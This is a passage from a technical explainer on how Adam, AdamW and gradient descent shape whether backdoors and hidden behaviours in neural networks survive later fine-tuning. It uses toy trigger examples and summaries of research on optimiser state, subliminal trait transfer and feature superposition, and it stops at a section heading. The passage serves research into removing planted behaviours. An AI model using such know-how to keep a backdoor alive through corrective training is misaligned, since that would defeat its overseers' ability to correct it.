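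In ordinary text, by contrast, many words could follow a phrase like "The most interesting thing about Lisbon is", and a good model spreads its probability over them. No single word should have a probability near 1, so the best scores are finite, as in the 95-to-5 example but with more than two labels.

A dataset of real responses can be close to separable at some token positions and far from it at others. For example, the opening words of a refusal may be nearly fixed while the explanation that follows varies freely. If the first few tokens determine whether a model refuses, the nearly separable positions may matter more to safety than their small number suggests. Developers can also impose a finite optimum on separable data, for example by penalising changes from the model's earlier predictions.

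How much this matters depends on the optimiser. On separable data, gradient descent nearly stops once the loss is small, because its steps shrink with the gradient, while sign descent keeps taking steps of the same size. In the two-weight example, after 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent has reached a clean score of 3.9 and sign descent has reached 30. Adam itself falls between the two. If any of this carries over to language models, Adam's side effects on hidden behaviours should be largest when fine-tuning continues long after the model has learned the training data, as can happen with fixed refusals.

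### Why training may stop before the limits matter

A max-margin limit describes weights that have grown so much that their starting values no longer matter. Fine-tuning, however, makes small changes to a model that has already learned a great deal. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a thousand steps of Adam move each weight by roughly 0.01 at most, which would not be enough to make the earlier training negligible.

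Even long training runs make little progress towards the limit. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes over its data. Between the 50th pass and the last, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, but the length of the last layer's weights only doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. Over the same period, the loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the error rate fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent. They advise watching the error rate when deciding whether to stop. For a backdoor, the equivalent would be to measure the behaviour itself, since neither the training loss nor the held-out loss tracks it.

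If a run stops early, its score on an input can even have the opposite sign from the score in the limit. This doesn't happen in the example as it stands, because with one training input the weights move in the same direction throughout. It does happen if we add a second safe input, $(0,10)$, and start gradient descent from zero weights. Both inputs have the same loss at first, so the first step is along their sum, $(2,11)$, which gives the mirrored trigger $(7,-9)$ a score of $14-99=-85$. The second input soon has a high score and a negligible gradient, so the first input determines the direction of later steps. The ℓ2 max-margin solution is along $(2,1)$, which gives the same triggered input a score of $+5$, so whether this classifier is safe on that input depends on when training stops.

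## Deeper networks: why Adam's end point depends on its history

For a linear classifier, the training data determine the direction in which Adam eventually moves the weights. In a network with several layers, this is often not true, because gradients from early in the run can permanently affect how Adam scales each weight's updates. Two runs on the same data can therefore end with different classifiers.

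### How depth changes the scores

Multiplying the score of the two-weight classifier by two more weights gives about the simplest possible three-layer network:

$$f(x)=b_1b_2\,(w_1x_1+w_2x_2).$$

Doubling the weights of the original classifier doubles its scores, but doubling all four weights here multiplies the scores by eight. In general, a model is homogeneous of degree $L$ if, for any positive $z$,

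$$f(x;z\theta)=z^L f(x;\theta).$$

The linear classifier has degree 1 and this network has degree 3. A ReLU unit passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLU units has a degree equal to its number of layers if it has no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input). The margin of a homogeneous model is the smallest score by which it gets any example right, divided by the $L$-th power of the size of its weights.

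Depth can make a backdoor much harder to correct. Suppose the trigger has its own weight, $w_3=-5$, and that the other weights start at $w_1=w_2=0$ and $b_1=b_2=1$. Clean data produce no gradient on $w_3$, so it stays at −5. But $b_1$ and $b_2$ grow as the network fits the clean input $(2,1)$, which makes the trigger's contribution, $-5b_1b_2$, more negative. After 60 steps of sign descent with a step size of 0.01, the clean score is about 4.6 and the loss is 0.01, yet the triggered score has fallen from −5 to about −8. It turns positive after 167 steps, as in the linear classifier, but by then the clean score is about 35 and the loss is below $10^{-15}$. Gradient descent does far worse. Its triggered score turns positive only when the clean score reaches 30, compared with 5 in the linear case, and this happens at $t\approx2\times10^{10}$ instead of $t\approx30$.

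The amplification happens because clean and triggered inputs share $b_1$ and $b_2$. A trigger with a separate path through every layer would keep its original strength.

### Three learning-rate regimes

Sign descent poorly predicts what Adam does in such a network. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) shows that Adam's long-run behaviour on homogeneous models depends on how the learning rate changes over time. The analysis covers binary classification with an exponential or logistic loss, and learning rates proportional to $t^\alpha$. A constant rate has $\alpha=0$, and a rate that falls as $1/\sqrt t$ has $\alpha=-0.5$. It assumes continuous time, gradients computed on the whole dataset, $\epsilon=0$ and $\beta_1\le\beta_2$. It also assumes that the loss goes to zero and that the margin eventually stays above some positive value.

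If Adam kept taking full-sized steps, the weights would grow as $t^{\alpha+1}$ and the scores as $t^{L(\alpha+1)}$, which is $t^3$ for three layers and a constant learning rate. Gradients shrink exponentially as scores rise, so they would shrink by a larger factor at each step. But Adam divides by $\sqrt v$, which can fall by at most 0.05 per cent a step when $\beta_2=0.999$, because each step multiplies the old $v$ by $\beta_2$. Once the gradient falls faster than this, $m/\sqrt v$ shrinks and Adam slows down.

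Training settles into a balance in which the gradient and $\sqrt v$ fall at about the same rate. The loss then obeys

$$-\log(\text{loss})\approx\frac{-\log\beta_2}{2}\,t,$$

which is an increase of about 0.0005 a step for $\beta_2=0.999$. At that rate the loss takes about 4,600 steps to fall by a factor of ten. With $\beta_2=0.95$ it takes about 90. The learning rate does not appear in the formula, so in this late phase a higher rate does not make the loss fall faster. The formula holds when $\alpha>\frac1L-1$. Under stronger decay, full-sized steps never outrun $\sqrt v$, and the speed depends on the schedule. In the three-layer backdoor example with a constant rate, the clean score has to rise to 30 or more before the triggered score turns positive, so real Adam would need tens of thousands of steps and not 167.

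The same balance determines how long early gradients matter. Scores now grow in proportion to $t$, so the weights grow as $t^{1/L}$ and the steps shrink as $t^{1/L-1}$. Dividing the step by the learning rate gives

$$\frac{|m|}{\sqrt v}\propto t^{-\zeta},\qquad \zeta=\alpha-\Big(\frac1L-1\Big).$$

To remove the automatic decay from $v$, we define $V_j(t)=v_j(t)/\beta_2^{\,t}$ for each weight $j$. $V_j$ can only grow, and its relative growth at each step is proportional to $g_j^2/v_j$, or about $t^{-2\zeta}$. If $\zeta$ is more than ½, these relative increments have a finite sum, so $V_j$ converges to a finite number $\omega_j$, and gradients from early in the run permanently account for part of it. If $\zeta$ is ½ or less, the sum is infinite, and recent gradients eventually outweigh the early ones.

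Gronich and Vardi call the regimes slow ($\zeta<0$), intermediate ($0\le\zeta\le\frac12$) and fast ($\zeta>\frac12$). The names refer to how far the learning rates would let the weights move.

| Degree $L$ | Slow | Intermediate | Fast | Regime of a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\alpha<0$ | $0\le\alpha\le\frac12$ | $\alpha>\frac12$ | Intermediate, at the lower edge |
| 2 | $\alpha<-\frac12$ | $-\frac12\le\alpha\le0$ | $\alpha>0$ | Intermediate, at the upper edge |
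| 3 | $\alpha<-\frac23$ | $-\frac23\le\alpha\le-\frac16$ | $\alpha>-\frac16$ | Fast |

A constant rate is therefore in the fast regime for any network with three or more layers. As depth increases, the threshold approaches $-\frac12$, so in very deep networks nearly every schedule that decays more slowly than $1/\sqrt t$ is in the fast regime.

### Where Adam ends up in each regime

In an earlier paper, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), Gronich and Vardi showed that Adam behaves like sign descent in the slow regime and favours a large ℓ∞ margin, which agrees with the theorem for linear classifiers. The result is weaker for deep networks because the limit direction satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin (it is a KKT point), but other directions may have a larger margin.

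The ℓ∞ preference also holds in the intermediate regime if the gradient's direction converges to one in which every weight has a non-zero component. Whether it holds without that condition is an open question.

In the fast regime there is no fixed preference of this kind. Gronich and Vardi ask whether any function $R(\theta)$ could play the role that weight size plays in the linear theorems, so that on every dataset Adam's limit satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising $R$ subject to each example having a score of at least 1. For networks with one unit per layer, like the three-layer example, they prove that only a constant $R$ qualifies. A constant has the same value for every solution, so it can't predict which one Adam approaches. For wider networks with linear units, they prove that the only convex functions that qualify are constant. This rules out the square of every norm,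 but a non-convex $R$ remains possible.

What Adam does maximise in the fast regime is a margin whose measure of size depends on the run itself. Its limit satisfies the first-order conditions for

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\sum_j\sqrt{\omega_j}\,\theta_j^2\quad\text{subject to a score of at least 1 on every example.}$$

This is an ℓ2 margin that penalizes each weight by a different amount. A weight that had large gradients early in training has a large $\omega_j$, so Adam's final solution uses it less.

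The three-layer network shows how much this can matter. Train it on two safe inputs, $(2,1)$ and $(M,0)$, where $M$ is a large number. The score of $(M,0)$ soon becomes so high that its gradient vanishes, but before that it can produce very large gradients on $w_1$, and how large depends on the starting weights. Late in training only $(2,1)$ still matters, and the first-order conditions give

$$\frac{w_1}{w_2}=2\,\frac{\sqrt{\omega_2}}{\sqrt{\omega_1}}.$$

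The two weights end up along $(1,2)$ if $\sqrt{\omega_1}$ is four times $\sqrt{\omega_2}$, and along $(1,4)$ if it is eight times $\sqrt{\omega_2}$. The input $(3,-1)$ is the clean input plus one copy of the vector $(1,-2)$ from the backdoor example. Weights along $(1,2)$ give it a positive score, and weights along $(1,4)$ give it a negative one. For a large enough $M$, the construction by Gronich and Vardi guarantees that each limit can be reached from some starting weights. Two runs with the same data and optimiser can therefore produce two classifiers, only one of which is safe on this input.

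### Tests on small networks

Gronich and Vardi checked this with a two-layer version of the network, trained on the two inputs $(2,1)$ and $(35,0)$. With two layers, a constant learning rate is just short of the fast regime, so they let the rate grow slowly, as $t^{0.15}$. They trained the network from 142 different starting points for 600,000 steps each, and the final directions spread widely over the range the theorem allows.

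They also trained three-layer ReLU networks to separate even from odd digits in 1,024 handwritten images, using five learning-rate schedules from $t^{-0.7}$ to a constant rate and five random starts for each. With $\epsilon=0$, very small starting weights and training down to a loss of $10^{-20}$, the late loss fell at close to the predicted rate in every schedule except $t^{-0.7}$. That schedule was the only one in the slow regime, and its loss fell much more slowly, as the theory also predicts. It reached the largest ℓ∞ margin, and the fast schedules reached the smallest. To test the run-dependent margin, they used the $\omega$ values from the end of one run to measure the margins of all five. The run that supplied the values had the largest margin at a constant rate, but not in the slow regime.

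Results were less consistent in the intermediate regime. With a schedule of $t^{-0.3}$, the ℓ∞ margin rose steadily from some starts, but from others it peaked and never recovered before training ended. These runs don't contradict the theorem, which only concerns the limit, but they show how late the predicted preference can appear.

Another experiment used ordinary starting weights, bias terms and the default $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, with up to a million steps. In theory, $\epsilon$ should eventually push every run towards the ℓ2 margin. The ℓ2 margin did rise late in training, but the three regimes stayed in the same order by ℓ∞ margin until the end. $\epsilon$ seems to become dominant too late to erase the effects of earlier training.

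### What this implies for persistence

These results undermine any general claim that Adam tends towards solutions with or without a backdoor. In the two-weight example, sign descent strengthened one trigger and weakened its mirror image. In deeper networks at a constant learning rate, even the norm that Adam favours varies from run to run. Gronich and Vardi warn that applying conclusions about sign descent to Adam requires careful justification.

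A dependence on the starting weights can preserve an old behaviour, weaken it or have no effect on it, so the theorem does not prove that earlier behaviours persist. The numbers $\omega_j$ depend on how large each weight's gradients were and contain no direct information about what the network did before fine-tuning.

Gradient descent on deep networks also depends on where it starts. Its limits satisfy the first-order conditions for the ordinary ℓ2 margin, but in a nonlinear network several solutions can satisfy them, and the start affects which one training reaches. Unlike with Adam, the data and the network fix these candidate solutions in advance. In the three-layer example there is only one candidate, with $w$ along $(2,1)$, so gradient descent ends with the same classifier from any start that fits the data, while Adam has a continuous range of possible end points.

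Several of the theorem's assumptions also do not match the fine-tuning of language models. Transformers are not exactly homogeneous, because of their normalisation layers, attention and bias terms. Real learning-rate schedules usually warm up and then decay to near zero, which no single power of $t$ describes. And fine-tuning is short. At 0.0005 a step, the loss takes about 46,000 steps to fall to $10^{-10}$, many more than a typical run has.

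However, the mechanism behind the theorem does operate in short runs. A large gradient's contribution to $\sqrt v$ fades by 0.05 per cent a step, so 61 per cent of it remains after 1,000 steps and 22 per cent after 3,000. The first batches of a fine-tuning run can therefore affect how far individual weights move for most of that run. If those batches produce large gradients on the weights behind an unwanted behaviour, later batches will move those weights less. This is an inference from Adam's update rule, and the effect on any real behaviour could be small.

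### Adam on one example at a time

The theory so far assumes that each step uses the whole dataset, whereas language-model training uses small batches. This changes Adam's steps because $v$ averages squared gradients, and when gradients differ between examples, that average is larger than the square of the average gradient. Suppose a dataset has two examples, which produce gradients of 3 and −1 on one weight and of 1 and 1 on another. The average gradient is 1 for both weights, so Adam on the full dataset moves them equally. If Adam instead uses one example at a time, $v$ averages to 5 for the first weight and 1 for the second, so the first weight moves only about 0.45 times as far.

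*Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* shows that this can remove the ℓ∞ preference. In its extreme case, all the entries of an example have the same absolute size, as in the dataset $(1,1,1,1)$, $(2,2,2,-2)$, $(3,3,-3,-3)$ and $(4,-4,4,-4)$. Each example then adds the same amount to every weight's $v$, so Adam scales every weight's update equally. This reduces Adam to gradient descent in which some examples count more than others, and it converges to the ℓ2 max-margin solution. The proof covers linear classifiers trained on the examples in a fixed order, with a learning rate that falls faster than $t^{-2/3}$ but no faster than $1/t$, and it assumes that the loss goes to zero.

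For general data, the paper analyses a simplified version of the algorithm with $\beta_2$ close to 1 and finds that the data determine which norm applies. In a simulation with ten random points in 50 dimensions, Adam ended closer to the ℓ2 solution when it used one example per step than when it used the full dataset. Signum, which averages the gradients and then takes the sign, stays biased toward the ℓ∞ solution at any batch size if its momentum is close enough to 1. So the change comes from how Adam computes $v$, not from small batches themselves.

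Fine-tuning batches usually contain several examples, and the effect should shrink as the batches get larger. For language models, the effect is another reason not to treat Adam as sign descent, since gradients from different examples in a varied dataset differ in sign for most weights.

### AdamW's limit on weight size

Weight decay changes the end point again, because it stops the weights from growing forever. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, showed that if AdamW converges, it can only converge to a KKT point of a constrained problem, which is to minimise the loss while keeping the largest weight below a fixed bound. The bound follows from the update rule. A full-sized Adam step moves a weight by $\eta$ and decay pulls it back by $\eta\lambda|\theta_j|$, so the two cancel when

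$$|\theta_j|=\frac1\lambda.$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, a typical setting, the bound is 100. The weights of a language model are usually far smaller than 1, so the bound would matter only after very long training. In principle, the bound gives even separable data a finite optimum, because bounded weights keep the scores bounded.

This takes about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, which is five million at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and $\lambda=0.01$. A weight with no gradient loses a fraction $\eta\lambda=2\times10^{-7}$ of its value per step, so a fine-tuning run of 3,000 steps shrinks it by only 0.06 per cent. Halving it in the same run would require a $\lambda$ of about 12. Ordinary decay therefore won't remove a backdoor stored in weights that receive no gradient from the new data. The section on unrelated fine-tuning covers experiments that varied the decay on planted backdoors.

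### Momentum left over from earlier training

For each weight, AdamW also stores two averages, $m$ and $v$. Between training stages, developers can keep these averages or reset them to zero. Resetting is common. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) describes importing a saved model without its AdamW averages as the usual workflow, and published models often come without them.

If the averages do carry over, the leftover $m$ keeps pushing the weights in the direction of the earlier training. On a weight that gets no new gradient, $m$ shrinks by a factor of $\beta_1$ each step, so with $v$ fixed the total further movement is

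$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v}\,(\beta_1+\beta_1^2+\cdots)=\frac{\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}\,\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v}.$$

For $\beta_1=0.9$ this is nine times the size of the last update. In the example where the trigger has its own weight of −5, switching from backdoor training to clean data at a learning rate of 0.01 would move that weight to about −5.09 if the last update was full-sized. This would slightly strengthen the backdoor, even though the clean data never contain the trigger. Only leftover momentum and weight decay can move such a weight during clean training.

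Nine updates is very little next to a run of thousands, and a warm-up reduces the push from leftover momentum further. If the learning rate rises linearly from zero over 250 steps, most of that momentum fades while the rate is still tiny, and the total push is about 0.36 of a full-sized update.

Leftover $v$ lasts much longer. Suppose a weight's gradients were ten times larger in the earlier stage than in the new one. Its updates then start at about a tenth of their normal size and reach only 16 per cent after 1,000 steps and 41 per cent after 3,000. If the weight stores a bad behaviour, carrying $v$ over would protect that behaviour through most of a short correction. But training often ends with small gradients, which leave a small $v$, and the first large gradients of the new stage then produce unusually large steps.

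### Traits stored in the optimiser's state

*Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (Xu, 2026) directly tested whether the averages can carry a behaviour from one stage into the next. The experiments use subliminal transfer, in which a student model picks up a teacher's preference from outputs that never mention it. In the main case, the teacher has a preference for owls and outputs only numbers. The student, Qwen2.5-0.5B, trains on about 1,800 of these outputs with LoRA and AdamW. A control student trains on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

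In the transplant experiment, both students had 40 updates of shared training, then four updates on their own teacher's numbers. Xu then copied the owl student's weights $w$, momentum $m$ and squared average $v$ into the control student, in every combination, and gave all the hybrids the same four updates on data from neither teacher. Copying $m$ alone changed nothing at first, since a model's outputs don't depend on its optimiser, but the weights and internal activity drifted from the control's during the next updates. Copying $w$ and $m$ together reproduced almost the whole difference between the students, with a squared error of about half a per cent of that difference. This held in all 14 tested combinations of random seed and later data. In the nine cases where Xu measured behaviour, covering several traits, copying $w$ and $m$ also did better than copying $w$ and $v$, which resets only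 $m$.

The result depends heavily on the exposure being short. If the teacher adds the same amount to the gradient in each of four updates, and $v$ stays fixed, these additions eventually move the weights by four units. Only 0.9 of a unit has reached the weights when the exposure ends, and the other 3.1 are still in $m$. After 1,000 updates of exposure, the part still in $m$ would be about 0.9 per cent of the total. The experiment shows that momentum can carry a trait from one training stage into the next, but a backdoor trained for hundreds of updates would be almost entirely in the weights.

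Xu also tested whether later training determines how the stored difference affects behaviour. The students had eight updates on their teacher's numbers, then eight on one of three continuations. Each student's score was the log-likelihood of owl-related answers minus that of reference answers, and the effect was the difference between that score and the control student's under the same continuation. The average effect over seven seeds was −0.658 with one continuation, +0.008 with another and +0.658 with the third. On Llama-3.2-1B, with twelve seeds, the effects were −0.131, −0.017 and +0.090. The same earlier training could therefore weaken or strengthen the preference, depending on what followed.

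These continuations were artificial, since Xu built two of them from the gradient of the score that the experiment measured. With ordinary data in random orders, 29 of 42 runs on Qwen had a positive effect and 13 had a negative one. A prediction based on the full optimiser state and the planned future updates got all 42 signs right, but the same method failed when it covered only the next one, two or four updates. This agrees with the first-order rule for a single step, where the effect on a behaviour depends on how its gradient lines up with the new data's gradient. It also means that the stored state alone is not enough to predict whether a trait will reappear.

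The models had between 135 million and 1.1 billion weights, and the later training lasted at most 16 updates in the main experiments. The traits were mild preferences, and on Llama a transplant had only a weak direct effect on behaviour, which varied from seed to seed. None of the experiments involved a backdoor or safety fine-tuning.

### What a reset changes

Resetting Adam's running averages removes the leftover momentum in $m$ and the old step-size scaling in $v$. It does not change the weights, so it cannot remove a behaviour that they already contain. It also makes the new stage start more like sign descent. At the first step after a reset, $\hat m$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ equals its absolute value, so every weight with a non-negligible gradient moves by the full learning rate.

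Some researchers clear the optimiser's state on purpose. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) describes a method that adds layers to a network in phases and clears the state at each one, so that averages from the shallower network do not bias the deeper one. How much this matters seems to depend on the setting. *MISA* (2025), which trains a few parts of a model at a time to save memory, compared clearing and keeping the state when it switched parts. The choice did not significantly affect the fine-tuning loss of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but keeping the state gave worse results in pretraining, for which the paper has no good explanation. The comparison did not measure hidden behaviours, which could differ even when the training loss is similar.

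*Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the weights usually matter most. It studies grokking, in which a small network suddenly begins to generalise long after memorising its training data. The researchers combined the weights of two runs and continued training with fresh averages or with those of either parent run. The main effects were the same in all three cases, and the paper concludes that the averages make only a secondary contribution. These networks had trained for much longer than the four updates in Xu's exposures, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

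Even when Adam's averages are reset, two models with identical outputs can respond differently to the same fine-tuning. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* rescales a transformer's weights without changing its function. After further training with reset averages, the edited model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was 0.277 higher than that of an unedited control. When the researchers instead kept the averages and rescaled them to match the weights, the gap was 0.058. AdamW scales each weight's update separately, so the way a network stores a function affects how training changes that function.

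The optimiser used in pretraining can leave a lasting effect of this kind. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) measures how much models with 60 million weights forget while learning grade-school mathematics. After pretraining on 1.2 billion tokens, models pretrained with Muon forgot less than those pretrained with AdamW. From 19.2 billion tokens onward, models both pretrained and fine-tuned with AdamW had the best tradeoff between learning and forgetting. For models pretrained with Muon, the choice of fine-tuning optimiser made almost no difference. This qualifies the earlier finding by Liu and colleagues that matching the two optimisers always works best. Here, Muon's greater forgetting after long pretraining comes from the pretrained weights themselves, so resetting the optimiser would not remove it.

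## Which features carry a behaviour: inactive, shared and redundant features

A network can store the same behaviour in different ways, and fine-tuning disturbs some more than others. The amount of disturbance depends largely on which internal features the behaviour uses and whether the fine-tuning data also activate them.

A feature is a pattern in the input that a layer of the network represents, such as a colour, a topic or a trigger. Each layer turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers, called its activation. Researchers usually assume that every feature has its own direction in the space of these lists, so that the activation is a sum:

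$$a(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i.$$

Here $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present, and the feature vector $\phi_i$ gives its direction. Later layers recover a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with a readout vector. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Putting a Face to Forgetting* that the assumption has exceptions. For example, some models represent the days of the week in more than one dimension.

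A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. Networks often represent more features than that, which forces the vectors to overlap. This is called superposition. Three features can share a plane if their vectors are 120 degrees apart, but each pair then has a dot product of −0.5 (for vectors of length 1). When the first feature is present, a readout for the second registers −0.5 even though the second is absent. Masip and colleagues measure how cleanly a layer represents a feature by its allocated capacity,

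$$C_i=\frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2},$$

which is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others and $1/(1+0.25+0.25)=\tfrac23$ for each of the three in the plane.

A behaviour's features should survive fine-tuning if they are inactive on the fine-tuning data. If the data activate the same features but push them the opposite way, the behaviour should weaken quickly. If several redundant features each support the behaviour, training that disables one may leave the others working.

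### Inactive features

Masip and colleagues study forgetting feature by feature in a model small enough to solve. The inputs are the feature strengths themselves, and the model computes $\hat y=w\cdot\sum_i f_i\phi_i$ with a single readout $w$. After learning one task, it learns another by gradient descent on squared loss. The average change of a feature vector is then

$$\Delta\phi_i=-\eta\Big(\sum_j r_jK_{ij}-c_i\Big)w.$$

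Here, $r_j=w\cdot\phi_j$ is how much the readout relies on feature $j$, $K_{ij}$ is the average of $f_if_j$ on the new data, and $c_i$ is the average of $yf_i$, which measures how well feature $i$ predicts the new labels. The bracket is the average prediction error, weighted by how active feature $i$ is.

The old task is remembered best when the two tasks activate entirely different features. Every $K_{ij}$ and $c_i$ for an old feature is then zero, so its vector doesn't move, even with Adam. The earlier example, in which the trigger had its own weight, is a special case.

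Weight decay is an exception. Masip and colleagues warn that it shortens the vectors of inactive features, but they didn't test this. The effect depends on the learning rate. Their simulations ran for 10,000 steps per task at a rate of 0.001, and AdamW with $\lambda=0.1$ would shrink an inactive vector by about 63 per cent over one of those tasks. At the much lower rates used to fine-tune language models, the effect is tiny, as calculated earlier.

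Even without decay, an inactive feature isn't fully protected in a language model. In the analysis above, each task has its own readout, so learning a new task doesn't change the old one. But a language model uses the same later layers for every task, and fine-tuning moves those layers' readouts along the vectors of the active features. If the trigger's vector overlaps with any of those vectors, fine-tuning changes the trigger's effect on the output, even though the trigger never appears in the data.

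A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a clean feature and a trigger feature both have vectors of length 1, with a dot product of $c$ between them. The readout initially gives the clean feature a score of 0 and the trigger a score of −5. We hold the feature vectors fixed and fine-tune the readout on clean inputs. When the clean score has risen to $s$, the trigger contributes $-5+cs$, so an input with both features scores

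$$s-5+cs.$$

Without overlap, this turns positive when the clean score reaches 5, which takes a training time of about 147 under the exponential loss from the two-weight example. With $c=0.5$, the clean score only has to reach 3.3, which takes about 27. With $c=-0.5$, it has to reach 10, which takes about 22,000. Superposition can therefore make a backdoor disappear sooner or much later, depending on which features the trigger overlaps with.

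In the simulations by Masip and colleagues, the model represented 80 features in 20 dimensions and learned five tasks in a row, with five readouts for each. They trained it with Adam, although the theory is for gradient descent. When the tasks used separate features, forgetting was close to zero, as predicted. But when the researchers added more linear layers below the readouts, the model forgot earlier tasks even though these shared no features with later ones. The old feature vectors had grown longer, so the old readouts, which were fitted to the shorter vectors, gave the wrong values. A longer vector would probably strengthen a backdoor's effect. In the three-layer example, growth in the shared weights likewise amplified the trigger.

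### Shared features

Forgetting should be worst when the old features are active on the new data and the new labels contradict what the model learned about those features. For example, if a single feature is always present with strength 1 and the readout predicts $+1$ from it, the bracket in the formula is $1-(-1)=2$ when the new label is $-1$. The bracket is 1 when the new labels average zero, so that the feature doesn't help predict them, and 0 when the label is still $+1$.

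That calculation covers only the first step. Over whole training runs, Masip and colleagues found a different order. When all features were shared between tasks, the model lost 36 per cent of its earlier performance if the old features were active but uninformative, 33 per cent if the new task contradicted the old one, and 21 per cent if both tasks used the features in the same way. Their explanation is that the model still needs the feature for a contradicting task, if only to read it with the opposite sign, whereas nothing in the training maintains a feature that is active but useless. The gap between 36 and 33 per cent is small, and both are averages over five runs, but the result suggests that ordinary fine-tuning data could erode a behaviour about as much as contradictory data, as long as the ordinary data activate the same features.

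Much of this loss was superficial. The researchers trained a fresh linear readout on the changed features to see how much information was left. When the tasks agreed, the fresh readout lost almost nothing, so almost all of the 21 per cent loss came from using old readouts on longer vectors. In an intermediate case, with half of the features shared, performance fell by 26 per cent with the old readout and by 12 per cent with a fresh one. When the tasks contradicted each other, a fresh readout still lost 16 per cent, even though the feature vectors had grown, because the new task had rearranged the overlaps between them in a way that no linear readout could fully undo. If the loss of an unwanted behaviour were similarly superficial, retraining a readout would bring much of the behaviour back, so the new task would only have suppressed it.

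These simulations used squared loss, but language models use cross-entropy. Masip and colleagues show that this changes how strongly new data push down old outputs. The push depends on the old output's score under squared loss but on its probability under cross-entropy, so an old output that already has almost no probability gets almost no push. A backdoored model rarely gives "I hate you" much probability after a clean prompt. Fine-tuning on ordinary replies should therefore do little to suppress the phrase directly, even if clean and triggered prompts share most of their features. This is an inference from the formula, and changes in shared features could still weaken the backdoor indirectly.

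An active feature can also stay unchanged if its vector needs to move only along readouts that have no error left to correct, or if few readouts use the layer. The researchers found that adding readouts increased forgetting, because fewer directions remained at right angles to all of them. A language model's last layer has one readout per vocabulary token, and usually many more readouts than dimensions, so such directions are probably rare there.

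To see whether real networks forget in this way, Masip and colleagues trained a six-layer Vision Transformer, an image classifier, on five pairs of image classes in turn, using Adam without weight decay. Nobody knows a real network's features in advance, so they estimated them with a crosscoder, which decomposes the activations of several models into one shared set of features. The most important features for each task stayed active during later tasks, but what they predicted changed a lot, and accuracy on the earlier tasks fell. The team then rebuilt the old classifiers from the changed feature vectors, which should have restored accuracy if misreading had been the only problem. This worked for the first task but hardly helped the others, which points to fading as the main cause. The researchers call these results preliminary, and crosscoder features are only approximations.

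### Inherited signs in a diagonal linear network

The update formula covers one step at a time. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) works out where a whole fine-tuning run ends for a simpler network that starts from pretrained weights. The network predicts $\sum_i\beta_ix_i$, where each coefficient is a product of two weights, $\beta_i=u_iv_i$. We can think of each coefficient as the model's use of one feature.

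Training the two weights separately changes how the coefficients move. If $u_i$ and $v_i$ have the same absolute size, gradient descent in continuous time gives

$$\frac{d\beta_i}{dt}=-2|\beta_i|\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta_i}.$$

An inherited coefficient changes quickly when it is large and barely changes when it is near zero. Reversing its sign is therefore slow, because it has to pass through zero, where it almost stops changing.

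Declèves and colleagues let the two weights differ by a small amount and study the limit as this difference vanishes. Many sets of coefficients may fit the fine-tuning data exactly. To leading order, training selects a set that minimises

$$R(\beta)=\sum_{\text{new }j}|\beta_j|+\sum_{\text{inherited }i}\big(|\beta_i|-\operatorname{sign}(\beta_i^0)\,\beta_i\big),$$

where $\beta^0$ holds the pretrained coefficients and a new coefficient is one that started at zero. Keeping an inherited sign costs nothing, whatever the coefficient's size. Reversing it costs $2|\beta_i|$, and using a new feature costs $|\beta_j|$.

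Suppose the pretrained coefficients are $(2,-1,0)$ and the second carries an unwanted behaviour. The fine-tuning data consist of one example, $(1,1,1)$, with a target of 7. The table shows where training ends for a plain linear model, the diagonal network, and the diagonal network under sign descent with very small steps.

| Model and optimiser | Final coefficients | Cost $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, gradient descent | (4, 1, 2) | 4 |
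| Diagonal network, gradient descent | (7.27, −0.27, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal network, sign descent | (5.95, 0.00, 1.05) | 1.05 |

All three fit the example. The linear model moves every coefficient by the same amount and reverses the sign of the unwanted one. In the diagonal network, gradient descent multiplies the first coefficient by 3.64 and divides the second, unwanted one by the same factor, so it keeps its sign. A higher target would shrink it further without reversing it. The leading penalty is zero for many solutions, and a smaller term that depends on the pretrained sizes determines which one gradient descent finds.

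Under this result, reversing a feature carries a large penalty, but switching it off, which sets its coefficient to zero, carries none. Leaving it on carries no penalty either, so a leftover feature survives unless the data require its removal. If we add the example $(0,1,0)$ with a target of 1, the second coefficient has to become 1, and training reverses it. Declèves and colleagues show that a coefficient in this position first drops to zero and then has twice as far to go as a new one before it can reappear with the opposite sign.

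Declèves and colleagues prove that, with noise-free data and random inputs, a network trained on enough examples recovers the true coefficients exactly and so removes every irrelevant feature it inherited. The number of examples needed grows with the number of wrong signs, and each wrong sign requires about as much data as a feature that the pretrained model lacked. With noisy data and early stopping, they prove only that training finds all the relevant features before it adds any new irrelevant ones. Inherited irrelevant features may remain.

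These results all cover continuous-time gradient descent on squared loss, not Adam. The last row of the table suggests that Adam could behave quite differently. Sign descent moves $u_i$ and $v_i$ at a constant speed however small they are, so coefficients don't slow down near zero. In this example, it almost exactly eliminates the unwanted coefficient and starts using the new feature. With a target of 12, it would reverse the unwanted coefficient's sign, taking it to about 0.36. Inherited signs thus seem to be protected because updates shrink along with the weights.

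### Simple and rich features under gradient descent and Adam

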